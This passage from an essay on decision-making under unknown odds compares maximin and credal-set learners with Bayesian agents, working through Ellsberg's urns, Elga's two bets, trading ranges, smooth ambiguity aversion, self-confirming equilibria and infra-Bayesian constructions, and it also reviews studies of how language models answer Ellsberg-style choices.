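This covers most of the standard models of aversion to unknown odds, including maximin and Hansen and Sargent's robust-control preferences. It doesn't cover some more psychological models, in which people may choose an option even though another single option beats it in every state. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that when one order beats another in this way, traders can build the better order from ordinary instructions to buy or sell a fixed amount within a price range.

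Aversion to unknown odds can still affect markets, because the theorem applies only to a trader who chooses one plan. A maximin trader who waits for the price and then reconsiders will still refuse to trade over a wide range of prices. A limit order helps her partly by committing her to trades that she would later want to cancel. So an economist who explains low trading by Knightian uncertainty also has to explain why traders don't place limit orders, or why they don't keep to them.

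Even a limit order that never trades between −1 and 1 can look Bayesian if the price may carry information. A maximin trader might place it because she assumes the worst about the final value separately at each price. A Bayesian might place the same order because she thinks the market is efficient, so the expected final value always equals the price and no trade is worth making.

### Two bandit experiments

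Manish Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* and compared it with Bayesian agents on bandit problems with two options, or arms. When they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent, as they should.

In one experiment, the agents knew only that the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step in an unknown way. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which has the better worst case (0.4 against 0.3). Each Bayesian agent was certain of one pair of extreme probabilities, and under one of those pairs, 0.7 and 0.4, the first arm is better. But the probabilities can also be 0.3 and 0.8,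 so a Bayesian who sticks to the first arm can lose an average of 0.5 per pull relative to the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3.

But a uniform prior gives the arms average chances of 0.5 and 0.6, so a Bayesian with that prior also picks the second arm every time. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the intervals alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use. That is a fair point about designing an agent, but an observer who sees only the pulls can't tell the infra-Bayesian agent from a Bayesian with a uniform prior who thinks the chances are redrawn at every step.

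The other experiment included a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In a dangerous world, but not a safe one, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but assigned no probabilities to the world being safe or dangerous. The greedy Bayesian agents, which always took the arm with the highest expected reward, started with either a 0.99 or a 0.01 probability that the world was dangerous.

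| Dangerous worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.60 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.60 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.40 |

The infra-Bayesian agent and the Bayesian with a prior of 0.99 also had the same 95th percentile of regret, 144.00. We would expect this from the saddle-point argument, because a possible loss of 1,000 makes the dangerous world the worst case, so the maximin policy is a best reply to a prior with most of its weight on danger. The Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 did badly because its prior was wrong for those worlds. Thompson sampling with the same prior hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

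The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. In a dangerous world, that arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm, so a median regret of 9.60 corresponds to pulling it once. In a safe world, the worse arm yields only 0.4 less per pull, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.60 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

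With these numbers, a Bayesian can be cautious with a prior on danger far below 0.99. Once it is clear which arm gives a reward more often, she values that arm at 0.7 − 10α, where α is her probability of danger, and the other arm at 0.3. She therefore avoids the trap whenever α is above 0.04. The designer of the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to estimate α, but the agent's caution improves its average reward only if more than about 4% of the worlds it meets are dangerous.

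## Several choices on the same evidence: where a fixed prior fails

A least favourable prior depends on the decision problem, so it can change with the payoffs even when the evidence and the credal set stay the same. An observer can therefore explain almost any single maximin choice with a prior, but there may be no prior that explains two such choices together.

Suppose we offer the maximin learner a choice between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure 2/5, and it takes the sure 2/5. Later we offer it the same choice with tails in place of heads, and it takes the sure 2/5 again. A Bayesian would make the first choice only if her probability of heads is at most 2/5, and the second only if it is at least 3/5, so no single probability of heads fits both. A private coin can't remove this disagreement, because each menu has only one bet.

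### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

The best-known example is another of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between red and black, and then between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". The prize is the same for every bet.

Most people choose red over black, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. A maximin learner that allows for any mix of black and yellow does the same:

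| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

Let b be a Bayesian's probability of black. She strictly prefers red to black only if b is below 1/3. Her probability of red-or-yellow is 1 − b, so she strictly prefers black-or-yellow only if b is above 1/3. No value of b gives her both preferences.

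The two problems differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow. In the choice between red and black, a yellow ball loses either way, and in the other choice it wins either way. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle requires people to ignore an outcome that their options share. According to *From Insurance to Urns*, Ellsberg constructed the example to challenge that principle.

If b = 1/3, a Bayesian is indifferent in both problems and may choose as most people do. Slightly unequal prizes rule this out. If bets on red and on black-or-yellow pay 10, while bets on black and on red-or-yellow pay 11, the maximin learner's choices don't change. But a Bayesian needs b to be at most 10/33 (about 0.30) to choose red, and at least 13/33 (about 0.39) to choose black-or-yellow.

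The same pattern appears even if the learner considers only some of the possible mixes. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar urn in which the agent's probability for one of the uncertain colours runs only from 2/9 to 4/9. The lowest chance for black is then 2/9, compared with 1/3 for red, and the lowest chance for red-or-yellow is 5/9, compared with 2/3 for black-or-yellow.

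Laboratory experiments still find this behaviour. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) used a design extremely close to Ellsberg's, and their subjects chose much as his did. But Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the full set of axioms behind subjective expected utility in *Ever since Ellsberg*, and found people's choices as consistent with them under unknown odds as under known ones. They also found more room for rival theories when the odds were unknown, and large differences between subjects. Ellsberg's pair of choices is a sensitive test, but it may not show how people typically handle unknown odds.

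### A range of prices without a trade

Dow and Werlang's investor, who neither buys nor sells within a range of prices, provides another test. For a ticket that pays 1 if our coin lands heads, a maximin learner buys only at prices below 1/4 and sells only at prices above 3/4. No prior would make a learner that maximizes expected profit refuse to trade at both 0.4 and 0.6, as the maximin learner does.

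Other things can cause such a range. A Bayesian who thinks the coin is fair, but has to pay a fee of 1/4 on every trade, also buys only below 1/4 and sells only above 3/4. She may also refuse to trade if she suspects the other party knows more. Ordinary risk aversion usually isn't enough, because a risk-averse Bayesian with no earlier bets can trade a small fraction of a ticket.

The observer also has to know what the learner already owns. A maximin learner with no tickets will pay at most 1/4 for a ticket on heads. Once it owns that ticket, adding one on tails guarantees a payout of 1. The pair is worth 3/4 more than the heads ticket alone, so the learner will now pay up to 3/4 for tails. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 1/4 would pay the same two prices. If the learner buys tails first, its prices match those of a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 3/4. So a learner with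 a single credal set can act like either of two Bayesians, depending on which ticket it buys first.

*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* compares such tickets to boots. A pair of boots can have a fair price even if a single boot doesn't, and somebody with a spare left boot will pay more for a right one. The essay uses this comparison to argue that nobody can turn this agent into a "money pump" by leading it through a series of trades to a certain loss. The proof for maximin is short. Suppose that the learner accepts a trade only if it doesn't reduce the lower expectation of everything it owns, and that it learns nothing new between trades. Its lower expectation starts at zero, so it can never become negative, as it would with a certain loss.

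### Elga's two bets

An agent that can't be led into a certain loss might still miss a certain gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, bases his objection to imprecise probabilities on this. Applied to our coin, his two bets are:

- Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails.
- Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails.

The agent knows it will be offered bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. It cares only about money, and nothing will change its opinion of the coin between the offers. Accepting both bets earns 5 whichever way the coin lands.

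A Bayesian accepts A if her probability of heads is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. A maximin learner that judges each offer separately refuses both, because each has a worst-case expectation of −3.75. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, and concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

Some defenders of imprecise probability accept that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Levi denied that an agent must use the same distribution in two different decisions. Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2, and replied that cowards may be rational. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this position, and asks readers to imagine the case vividly.

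Elga then considers rules that would make the agent accept at least one bet. One such rule is to value every bet at the midpoint of the agent's interval. An agent with the interval [10%, 80%] would then bet exactly as if its probability were 45%, and would value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. He objects that evidence too vague to support an exact probability can hardly support an exact price.

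Another proposal is that the agent's interval narrows when the agent acts. Refusing A would change the interval from [10%, 80%] to [60%, 80%], and the agent would then accept B. Elga rejects this because, by the same reasoning, somebody unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, even though their choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

The agent could instead keep its interval but plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has refused A or was never offered it, so Elga sees no reason why she should have to accept B in the first case but not the second. He makes the same reply to the idea that two refusals can each be permissible but form an irrational sequence. Resolute choice theorists disagree, because they think a plan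 can itself give a rational agent a reason to act.

Elga lists maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets, but a maximin learner that looks ahead and counts everything it owns will accept both. If the learner already has A when B is offered, it accepts B, because the two bets together guarantee 5, whereas the lower expectation of A alone is −3.75. If it doesn't have A, it refuses B. It can therefore foresee that it will end up with 5 if it accepts A and nothing if it refuses A, so it accepts A. This learner doesn't need to commit to a plan or change its beliefs. It also treats Sally's two situations alike, since it refuses B in both.

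A Bayesian whose probability of heads is between 40% and 60% also accepts both bets. So Elga's bets distinguish a Bayesian only from a learner that judges each offer on its own or follows a more permissive rule than maximin.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Such rules can produce choices that neither a Bayesian nor a maximin learner would make. Under Levi's rule, a learner with the coin's interval may take a sure 2/5 over the bet on heads. If we also offer the bet on tails, the learner may switch to the bet on heads. A Bayesian who prefers the payment to the bet on heads gives tails a probability of at least 3/5, so she would take the bet on tails. A maximin learner ranks every option by a single number, so adding an option never makes it switch from one existing option to another.

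In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) defends choices that depend on the menu in this way. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. If one of them exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong faith is worth −11, and a secular life is worth −10. If none exists, a secular life is worth 0 and any faith is worth −1. Blaise, the person choosing, has the same evidence about every god and is attracted to each faith by its large possible reward.

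But Blaise has no reason to choose one faith over another. Choosing among m faiths at random would be worth −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists. With more than 20 faiths, this is worse than −10, so a secular life is better whatever the truth is. Nehring concludes that Blaise has no good grounds for choosing any particular faith. Nehring thinks that whether an option is a sound choice can depend on what else is available, so he rejects the usual requirement that choices be consistent across menus.

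### Planning for both choices

Looking ahead is enough in Elga's case because the learner can end up with both bets. In experiments, people often make several choices knowing that only one, drawn at random, will count. Suppose that a fair coin selects one of the two Ellsberg problems and the learner must plan for both beforehand. It has four plans:

| If the choice is red or black | If the choice is black-or-yellow or red-or-yellow | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
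|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Black or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Black | Red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red | Red or yellow | 2/3 − b/2 | 1/3 |
| Black | Black or yellow | 1/3 + b/2 | 1/3 |

The pair of choices most people make wins with probability ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 2/3 = 1/2. The opposite pair wins with probability ½b + ½(1 − b) = 1/2, whatever the urn contains. The two pairs are therefore equally good under maximin, and a Bayesian with b = 1/3 could choose either. The experimenter's coin has the same effect as the coin that Raiffa recommended tossing.

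The unequal prizes show this more clearly. For every possible urn, the usual pair of choices now has an expected payoff of 5, and the opposite pair has an expected payoff of 5.5. A maximin learner that plans for both problems therefore chooses black and red-or-yellow, as a Bayesian with b = 1/3 would. As with Raiffa's coin, it has to keep to its plan, because if it applies maximin again after the coin selects a problem, it goes back to red or to black-or-yellow.

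The match also fails if someone can fill the urn after seeing how the coin lands. The opposite pair's lowest chance of winning then falls to 1/6 (the average of 0 and 1/3), so the learner strictly prefers the usual pair.

The minimax theorem supplies a matching prior for any single plan made in advance under a fixed utility. An observer can therefore rule out every fixed prior only if the learner evaluates some choices separately, or if its utility changes while its beliefs stay the same.

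The utility could change if a company used the same program for different customers. Suppose on Monday it advises someone with a ticket on heads, and on Tuesday someone with a ticket on tails. Each customer can sell the ticket for 2/5. If the program applies maximin to each customer separately, it recommends that both sell. A Bayesian program with a fixed prior would recommend that at least one keep the ticket. But if the company pooled the two customers' winnings and planned for both days together, maximin would recommend keeping both tickets, provided the same toss settles both.

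### A prior that doesn't lead to Bayesian choices

A learner can hold a prior over hypotheses and still choose like someone who dislikes unknown odds. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed such a rule, called smooth ambiguity aversion. As in the Bayesian formula with two layers, the agent has weights μ(m) on models m, and u measures how good an outcome is. But it applies a further function φ to the expected utility under each model before it takes the average:

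V(f) = Σ_m μ(m) φ(Σ_s m(s) u(f(s))).

If φ is linear, this gives the same choices as expected utility. If φ is concave, an act loses value when its expected utility varies from model to model. We can then no longer swap the order of the two sums, so the prior over models matters even for a single toss.

One possible choice is φ(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/(1 − e^(−α)), where a larger α means a stronger dislike of unknown odds. With α = 4 and a prior that puts equal weight on 1/4 and 3/4 as the chance of heads, the agent values a bet on either heads or tails at about 0.39. It therefore takes a sure 2/5 over either bet, just like the maximin learner. With a prior spread evenly over the interval from 1/4 to 3/4, each bet is worth about 0.46, and for an agent certain that the coin is fair, each is worth 0.5. All three agents forecast heads with probability 1/2. As α increases, the value of each bet under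 the two-point prior falls towards the maximin value of 1/4.

Yet this agent refuses to trade at only one price, rather than over a range. Greinecker and Kuzmics derive a formula for its demand for an asset. If we apply it to the ticket on heads, with the two-point prior and α = 4, the agent buys about a fifth of a ticket at a price of 0.45, sells about a fifth at 0.55, and doesn't trade at exactly 0.5. At 0.45 or 0.55, a Bayesian who cares only about expected profit would buy or sell as much as the market allowed, while a maximin learner wouldn't trade.

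Small trades alone don't identify this agent, because a Bayesian who strongly dislikes risk can also trade cautiously. Greinecker and Kuzmics point out that in some financial models, aversion to unknown odds is indistinguishable from a much stronger aversion to risk. An observer can try to separate the two by also offering bets with known odds. In the coin example, the smooth agent values a bet with a known chance of 1/2 at 0.5 but the bet on heads at only 0.39.

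So even if an investigator found a full set of prior weights inside a program and confirmed that the program updated them by Bayes' rule, its choices might not maximise expected utility.

### Ellsberg choices put to language models

Several research groups have given language models choices with unknown odds. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Urn C contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn U contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. The models had to choose an urn for a $20 bet on red, and then an urn for a $20 bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times and chose Urn C for both colours every time.

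A Bayesian could give the same answers. If she thinks red and black equally likely in Urn U, she is indifferent in both choices, but the prompt didn't allow that answer, so she could pick the known urn both times. The prompt also listed the known urn first both times, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100% too. That is a concern for models of this kind, because *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of 20 models, found that conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options, while models trained to reason were not.

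*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model chose between a known 50/50 chance and an unknown mix, for prizes of various sizes. When the odds were known, it followed expected value closely and showed little loss aversion. But when one option had unknown odds, it almost always chose the other. Here too, the two options had the same expected value, so a Bayesian with an even prior could have chosen either.

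They also tried to change the model's emotional state. It chose the known odds less often when they added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations, especially if the prizes were large, and slightly more often when they prompted it to act sad. Neither change gave the model any information about the unknown mix, so its choices depended on something other than evidence about the odds.

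Newer models also tend to choose the safer of two options with equal expected value when all the odds are known. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave models a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two others took the gamble in at least 94.3% of trials where it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% of trials where it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most of the models in the study took the gamble in 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. A similar tendency could produce Ellsberg's pattern without a credal set.

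Models could also have learned the pattern from human text, which contains many descriptions of Ellsberg's problem along with the answer most people give. Unless researchers deliberately train a network to be ambiguity-averse, there is no obvious reason its training would lead it to calculate worst cases. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback also makes larger models' preferences more human-like, though they didn't test this.

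They also found that descriptions of people can strongly affect the answers. They told the models to act as rational investors and asked them about gambles with known odds. Adding a summary of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's findings on human biases lowered the probability of a rational answer by about 29 percentage points, even though the models were still told to be rational.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that could test this explanation directly. Before offering bets on a fair coin, the researchers told some models that most people had rejected most of the bets, and others that most people had accepted them. They also varied whether the reported experiment had 43 or 10,583 participants. We could do the same with Ellsberg's urns by telling a model that most people had chosen the unknown urn.

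Researchers can also study such choices without testing for aversion to unknown odds. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. He estimated how reliably each model chose the option with the highest expected utility, on a scale from random choice to perfect maximisation. His statistical model assumes that the agent values options by expected utility, so, as he acknowledges, it can't detect aversion to unknown odds. He also found that, with a realistic number of choices, he could learn little about an agent's beliefs and utilities separately, because different combinations of the two fit the data about equally well.

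A better test would avoid ties. The known urn could have 45 red, 45 black and 10 white balls, while the other still has 100 red or black balls in an unknown mix. A model that consistently chose the known urn for both colours, whichever urn the prompt listed first, would fit no fixed prior, because the probabilities of red and black in the unknown urn can't both be 45% or less.

We could then offer the same model a bet that two draws with replacement from the unknown urn will match in colour. If the share of red balls is r, this bet wins with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is never below 1/2. A maximin learner and every Bayesian who accepts that description would prefer this bet to a 45% chance of winning from the known urn. If the model still chose the known urn, worst-case reasoning couldn't explain its choice, but a learned habit of avoiding urns described as "unknown" could.

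## An adversary who responds to the agent's policy

A Bayesian whose probability of black stays the same whatever she bets on cannot make the usual choices about Ellsberg's three-colour urn. But a Bayesian may think that the urn's contents depend on her bet. If her only hypothesis is that an opponent reads her policy and responds in the worst way the credal set allows, she makes every choice a maximin learner makes.

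### One hypothesis for every choice

Let C be a credal set, and write U(π, P) for the expected utility of following policy π if P is the true member of C. For each policy π, let w(π) be a member of C under which that policy does worst. (If there are finitely many possible histories, such a member exists because C is closed.) Now define an environment that behaves like w(π) whenever the agent's policy is π. A Bayesian who is certain of this environment gives π the value

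V(π) = U(π, w(π))

= min_{P∈C} U(π, P).

The first line follows from the definition of the environment and the second from the definition of w(π). The result is the lower expectation of π, so she ranks all policies exactly as maximin does.

The proof doesn't need the minimax theorem, a convex set or a private coin. A least favourable prior only has to give the same best option as maximin, and it may change whenever someone adds an option. The policy-reading hypothesis reproduces maximin's whole ranking and stays the same when the set of options changes.

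Suppose she is certain that somebody adds the urn's 60 black or yellow balls after learning her bet. If she bets on black, he makes them all yellow, and if she bets on red-or-yellow, he makes them all black. He can't affect her chances if she bets on red or on black-or-yellow. Each bet then has its lowest possible chance of winning, so she strictly prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, as most people do. She would keep these preferences even if the prize were 10 for the bets she prefers and 11 for the other two.

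She doesn't violate Savage's sure-thing principle either. She believes the colour of the ball depends on the bet, so "the ball is yellow" isn't a state of the world that stays fixed when she changes her choice.

### What the adversary has to know

The hypothesis has to specify when the adversary moves. In Dominiak and Duersch's *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (2015), subjects made both of Ellsberg's choices about an urn with 10 red balls and 20 black or yellow ones. Both bets counted, and each had its own draw. If somebody fills the urn once for both draws, the usual pair of bets and the opposite pair each win one bet on average, whatever the mix of black and yellow. The two pairs were also equally good when a coin selected one of the two choices. So a filler who moves once gives someone who cares only about the expected number of wins no reason to prefer the usual pair. Dominiak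 and Duersch point out that the standard models of aversion to unknown odds in effect assume a separate game against a hostile Nature for each choice.

A private coin protects the agent only if the adversary can't see how it lands before he moves. *Randomize at your own Risk* makes a similar point about experiments that pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision. In those experiments, the protection also requires subjects to consider their decisions together.

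The hypothesis also has to include the agent's utility. If a program used it to advise a customer with a ticket on heads and then one with a ticket on tails, the program would have to switch from certainty that the chance of heads is 1/4 to certainty that it is 3/4, although the coin had not changed. A Bayesian could keep a single hypothesis by believing in an adversary who reads utilities as well as policies, but that adversary would have to know what every customer wants, including wishes they have never revealed.

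Finally, the adversary has to know the agent's whole policy. An agent that guesses each of ten tosses has 2^1023 deterministic policies, and the Bayesian's hypothesis must specify the environment's response to each one. The rule "use the worst member of C" is short, but applying it takes the same minimisation that the maximin learner performs, so the Bayesian saves no work by moving the minimum from her decision rule into her hypothesis.

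### Expected utility and the choice of states

In *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, Grabiszewski (2016) argues that this kind of rescue is always worth checking for. Savage's theory starts from a list of possible states of the world, and a researcher can't observe which states a subject has in mind. If the subject's choices conflict with expected utility, that rejects the theory only for the states the researcher had assumed.

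Grabiszewski finds other states by letting each state specify the consequence of every available act, as a policy-reading hypothesis also does. Ellsberg's four bets can each win or lose, so there are 2^4 = 16 states. He then gives each bet a probability of winning that fits the subject's ranking, and treats the four results as independent. Maximizing expected utility with these probabilities gives the usual choices, but only three of the 16 states correspond to drawing a ball of one colour, and together they have a probability of about 0.18. Grabiszewski calls the other thirteen unreasonable.

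In one of those thirteen states, the bet on black-or-yellow would win and the other three would lose. No single ball from an urn with fixed contents could give these results, but a hostile filler could arrange for the same draw to produce a yellow ball if she bets on black and a black ball if she bets on red-or-yellow.

Grabiszewski also gives a simpler explanation with just one unreasonable state, in which the bets on red and on black-or-yellow win and the other two lose. The probability of this state can be as small as we like. He suggests the state could represent a subject's misunderstanding or miscalculation, and cites a test of elementary arithmetic on which only a third of undergraduates at one college got every answer right. Joseph Kadane had proposed a similar explanation for the two-urn problem in 1992, in which the subject has a tiny suspicion that the experimenter is malevolent.

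A tiny probability is enough only because the bets are otherwise tied. Suppose the usual bets pay 10, their rivals pay 11, and a Bayesian otherwise considers the three colours equally likely. For her to choose the usual bets, Grabiszewski's extra state needs a probability above 1/16. If she relies on a hostile filler instead, the probability that the filler is hostile must exceed 2/11, or about 18%.

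Grabiszewski's method can't explain every choice. It requires the subject to rank the options consistently, and to rank an act that could turn out well or badly strictly between its best and worst results. He imagines someone who breaks the second condition by preferring a holiday in Hawaii, which might be good or bad, to one in Georgia that is certain to be good, because she wants to find out what Hawaii is like. A maximin learner that allows for an urn with no black balls also breaks it, because it values the bet on black no more than a certain loss. The policy-reading hypothesis covers that learner only by assuming that the bet on black can't win.

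With so much freedom, expected utility requires little more of the subject than a consistent ranking of this kind. Grabiszewski stresses that failing to reject the theory doesn't mean accepting it. He objects to motivating rival theories only with experiments such as Ellsberg's. He thinks a robust test has to include further choices that rule out the extra states.

However, further bets can't rule out an adversary who reads the policy, because the two-line proof covers them too. Suppose that along with a bet on black, we offer a ticket that pays the same prize if the urn contains no black balls. For someone certain that the urn's filler is hostile, the ticket adds little to the bet. The worst he can do against the pair is put in exactly one black ball, so that the ticket loses and the bet wins with probability 1/90. The maximin learner gives the pair the same value.

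Changing the filler's motives is more informative. In one version of Dominiak and Duersch's experiment, another subject filled the urn and gained whenever the bettor lost. In a second version, the filler gained whenever the bettor won. Bettors had the same information about the numbers of balls in both versions. About half of them chose the usual pair of bets when the filler was hostile, and fewer than a quarter did when the filler was friendly. Most bettors in the friendly version bet on the same colour in both choices, which pays if the filler favours that colour.

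In a third version, the experimenters filled the urn without saying how, as in a standard Ellsberg experiment. The results differed significantly from those with a friendly filler but not from those with a hostile one. A maximin learner whose credal set depended only on the numbers of balls would have chosen the same way in all three versions. The differences between versions suggest that at least some people think about who filled the urn and why. This gives some independent support to the idea of an adversary, although about half the subjects didn't choose the usual pair even when the filler was hostile.

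### Comparing choices with forecasts

Forecasts provide another test. Suppose a Bayesian prefers a sure 2/5 to a bet that pays 1 on heads because she is certain that an adversary has set the chance of heads to 1/4. She must then also forecast heads with probability 1/4. If the coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the record favours a fair coin over her hypothesis by

2^60 × (2/3)^40,

or about 10^11 to 1. Her log loss is nearly 37 bits higher than that of someone who announced 1/2 every time.

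The credal-set learner makes the same choice but claims only that the chance is between 1/4 and 3/4. Sixty heads in 100 tosses fit that claim well, so they give no reason to think it is false, though the learner may be too cautious.

The Bayesian's forecasts stay wrong if she is certain she faces the adversary, but she could correct them by giving the adversary a probability of 99.9% and a fair coin 0.1%. The same record would then leave her almost sure that the coin is fair. She would start to take the bet on heads, while a learner whose interval has stayed at [1/4, 3/4] would still prefer the payment, so their choices would no longer match.

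This test works best when the forecasts don't affect the learner's payoff. If we reward accuracy, the forecast becomes part of the policy and the two-line proof applies again. Suppose a maximin learner holds the bet on heads and also incurs a small Brier penalty for its forecast. If it evaluates the bet and the penalty together, the worst chance of heads for the total is 1/4, so it too announces 1/4. It does this to protect its total payoff, not because it believes the chance is 1/4.

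### Pessimism about options that nobody tries

A more careful Bayesian can reply that the adversary sets the chance to 1/4 only if she bets on heads. If she takes the sure payment, the coin doesn't affect her payoff, so every chance in the interval is equally bad for her, and the construction doesn't specify which one the adversary picks. She can expect 60% heads whenever she refuses the bet, forecast the tosses well, and still refuse every time.

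Game theorists call a similar situation self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given beliefs that fit everything she has observed, but what she observes depends on what she does. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to players who dislike unknown odds.

In the main example, a player can take a safe payoff slightly above 1 or play one of two games in which she tries to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the high-stakes game pays 4 and 0. A Bayesian whose beliefs about opponents don't depend on her own choice never takes the safe payoff, because her better guess in the high-stakes game has an expected payoff of at least 2. A maximin player who can't randomise may take it every time, because a wrong guess in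 either game pays less. If she does, she learns nothing about the opponents and so gets no evidence against her pessimism.

A player with a milder dislike of unknown odds may settle in the low-stakes game, because long experience shows that a guess there is worth 1.5 on average, while the high-stakes game remains unfamiliar. Battigalli and colleagues prove that when players can observe their own payoffs, a stronger aversion to unknown odds never removes an equilibrium and can add new ones. In the long run, players know the value of the option they keep choosing, so the aversion only makes the untried options look worse. *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017) shows that a sophisticated agent who actively experiments can also settle into such habits.

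An ordinary Bayesian can also refuse to experiment and be wrong about an option she never tries, so such a refusal doesn't prove that a learner has a credal set. If the Bayesian thinks an untested slot machine pays 1 with probability 1/4, and she knows another pays 1 with probability 2/5, she may stay with the familiar one forever.

This kind of pessimism disappears if players receive the same information whatever they do. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in this case, again with observable payoffs, every type of self-confirming equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best against what the others actually do. In the coin example, we could toss the coin in public whether or not anyone bets. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, someone who had refused every bet would know roughly what betting on heads would have earned.

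That conclusion assumes that the coin doesn't respond to the bet. A Bayesian who believes in a policy-reading adversary can watch the same tosses and still think there would have been fewer heads if she had bet on them. To test her belief, the experimenter has to get her to take the bet, for example by using a lottery that sometimes bets on heads for her. If the lottery never bets on tails, the worst chance of heads in those rounds is 1/4, whether the adversary moves before or after the lottery. Sixty heads in 100 such rounds would again count against her belief by 10^11 to 1.

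She might then say that the adversary interferes only with bets that she places freely. We can answer this by adding a bonus of 0.16 to the payoff of the bet on heads, whichever way the coin lands. The bet's worst-case value then rises from 0.25 to 0.41, and both learners freely choose it over the sure 2/5. The tosses now test the belief that made her refuse the bet without the bonus.

We could also ask for her forecasts about options she doesn't take. She should announce a 1/4 chance of heads if she were to bet on heads and a 3/4 chance if she were to bet on tails. A learner that holds only the interval for the coin has no reason to answer the two questions differently. So this difference can appear before the first toss if both answer honestly.

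### Policy-dependent environments as sets of ordinary ones

Infra-Bayesians have a construction that works in the opposite direction, turning an environment that depends on the agent's policy into a set of ordinary environments, which respond only to actions. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains 1. A predictor has already put 10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

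The construction is called the Nirvana trick:

1. For each possible policy, write down an ordinary environment in which the predictor has already guessed that policy.
2. Add a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana, if it ever acts against the guess.
3. Put all these environments into one set and apply maximin.

| Agent's choice | Predictor guessed one box | Predictor guessed both boxes | Lowest value |
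|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 10 | Infinite | 10 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore takes only the opaque box. Without the infinite rewards, a wrong guess would give 0 for taking the opaque box alone and 11 for taking both boxes. The lowest values would then be 0 for the opaque box alone and 1 for both, so a maximin agent would take both.

The infinite reward affects the choice only by removing wrong guesses from the worst case. Crossing out those cases by hand would make the list of permitted environments depend on the agent's policy. The trick is meant to express that dependence with a fixed set of ordinary environments.

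The same trick can turn the policy-reading adversary back into a set of environments. In one environment, the adversary guesses that the agent will bet on heads and sets the chance of heads to 1/4. In another, he guesses tails and sets it to 3/4. The agent gets an infinite reward if the guess is wrong, so each bet's lowest value is 1/4, as with the original credal set. An observer who sees only the bets can't tell which of these descriptions the agent uses.

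The trick fails if the guesses cover only policies that never randomise. An agent that tosses a private coin will then contradict every guess with some probability, so its expected reward is always infinite. This is another reason infra-Bayesians treat the agent's coin as part of the environment.

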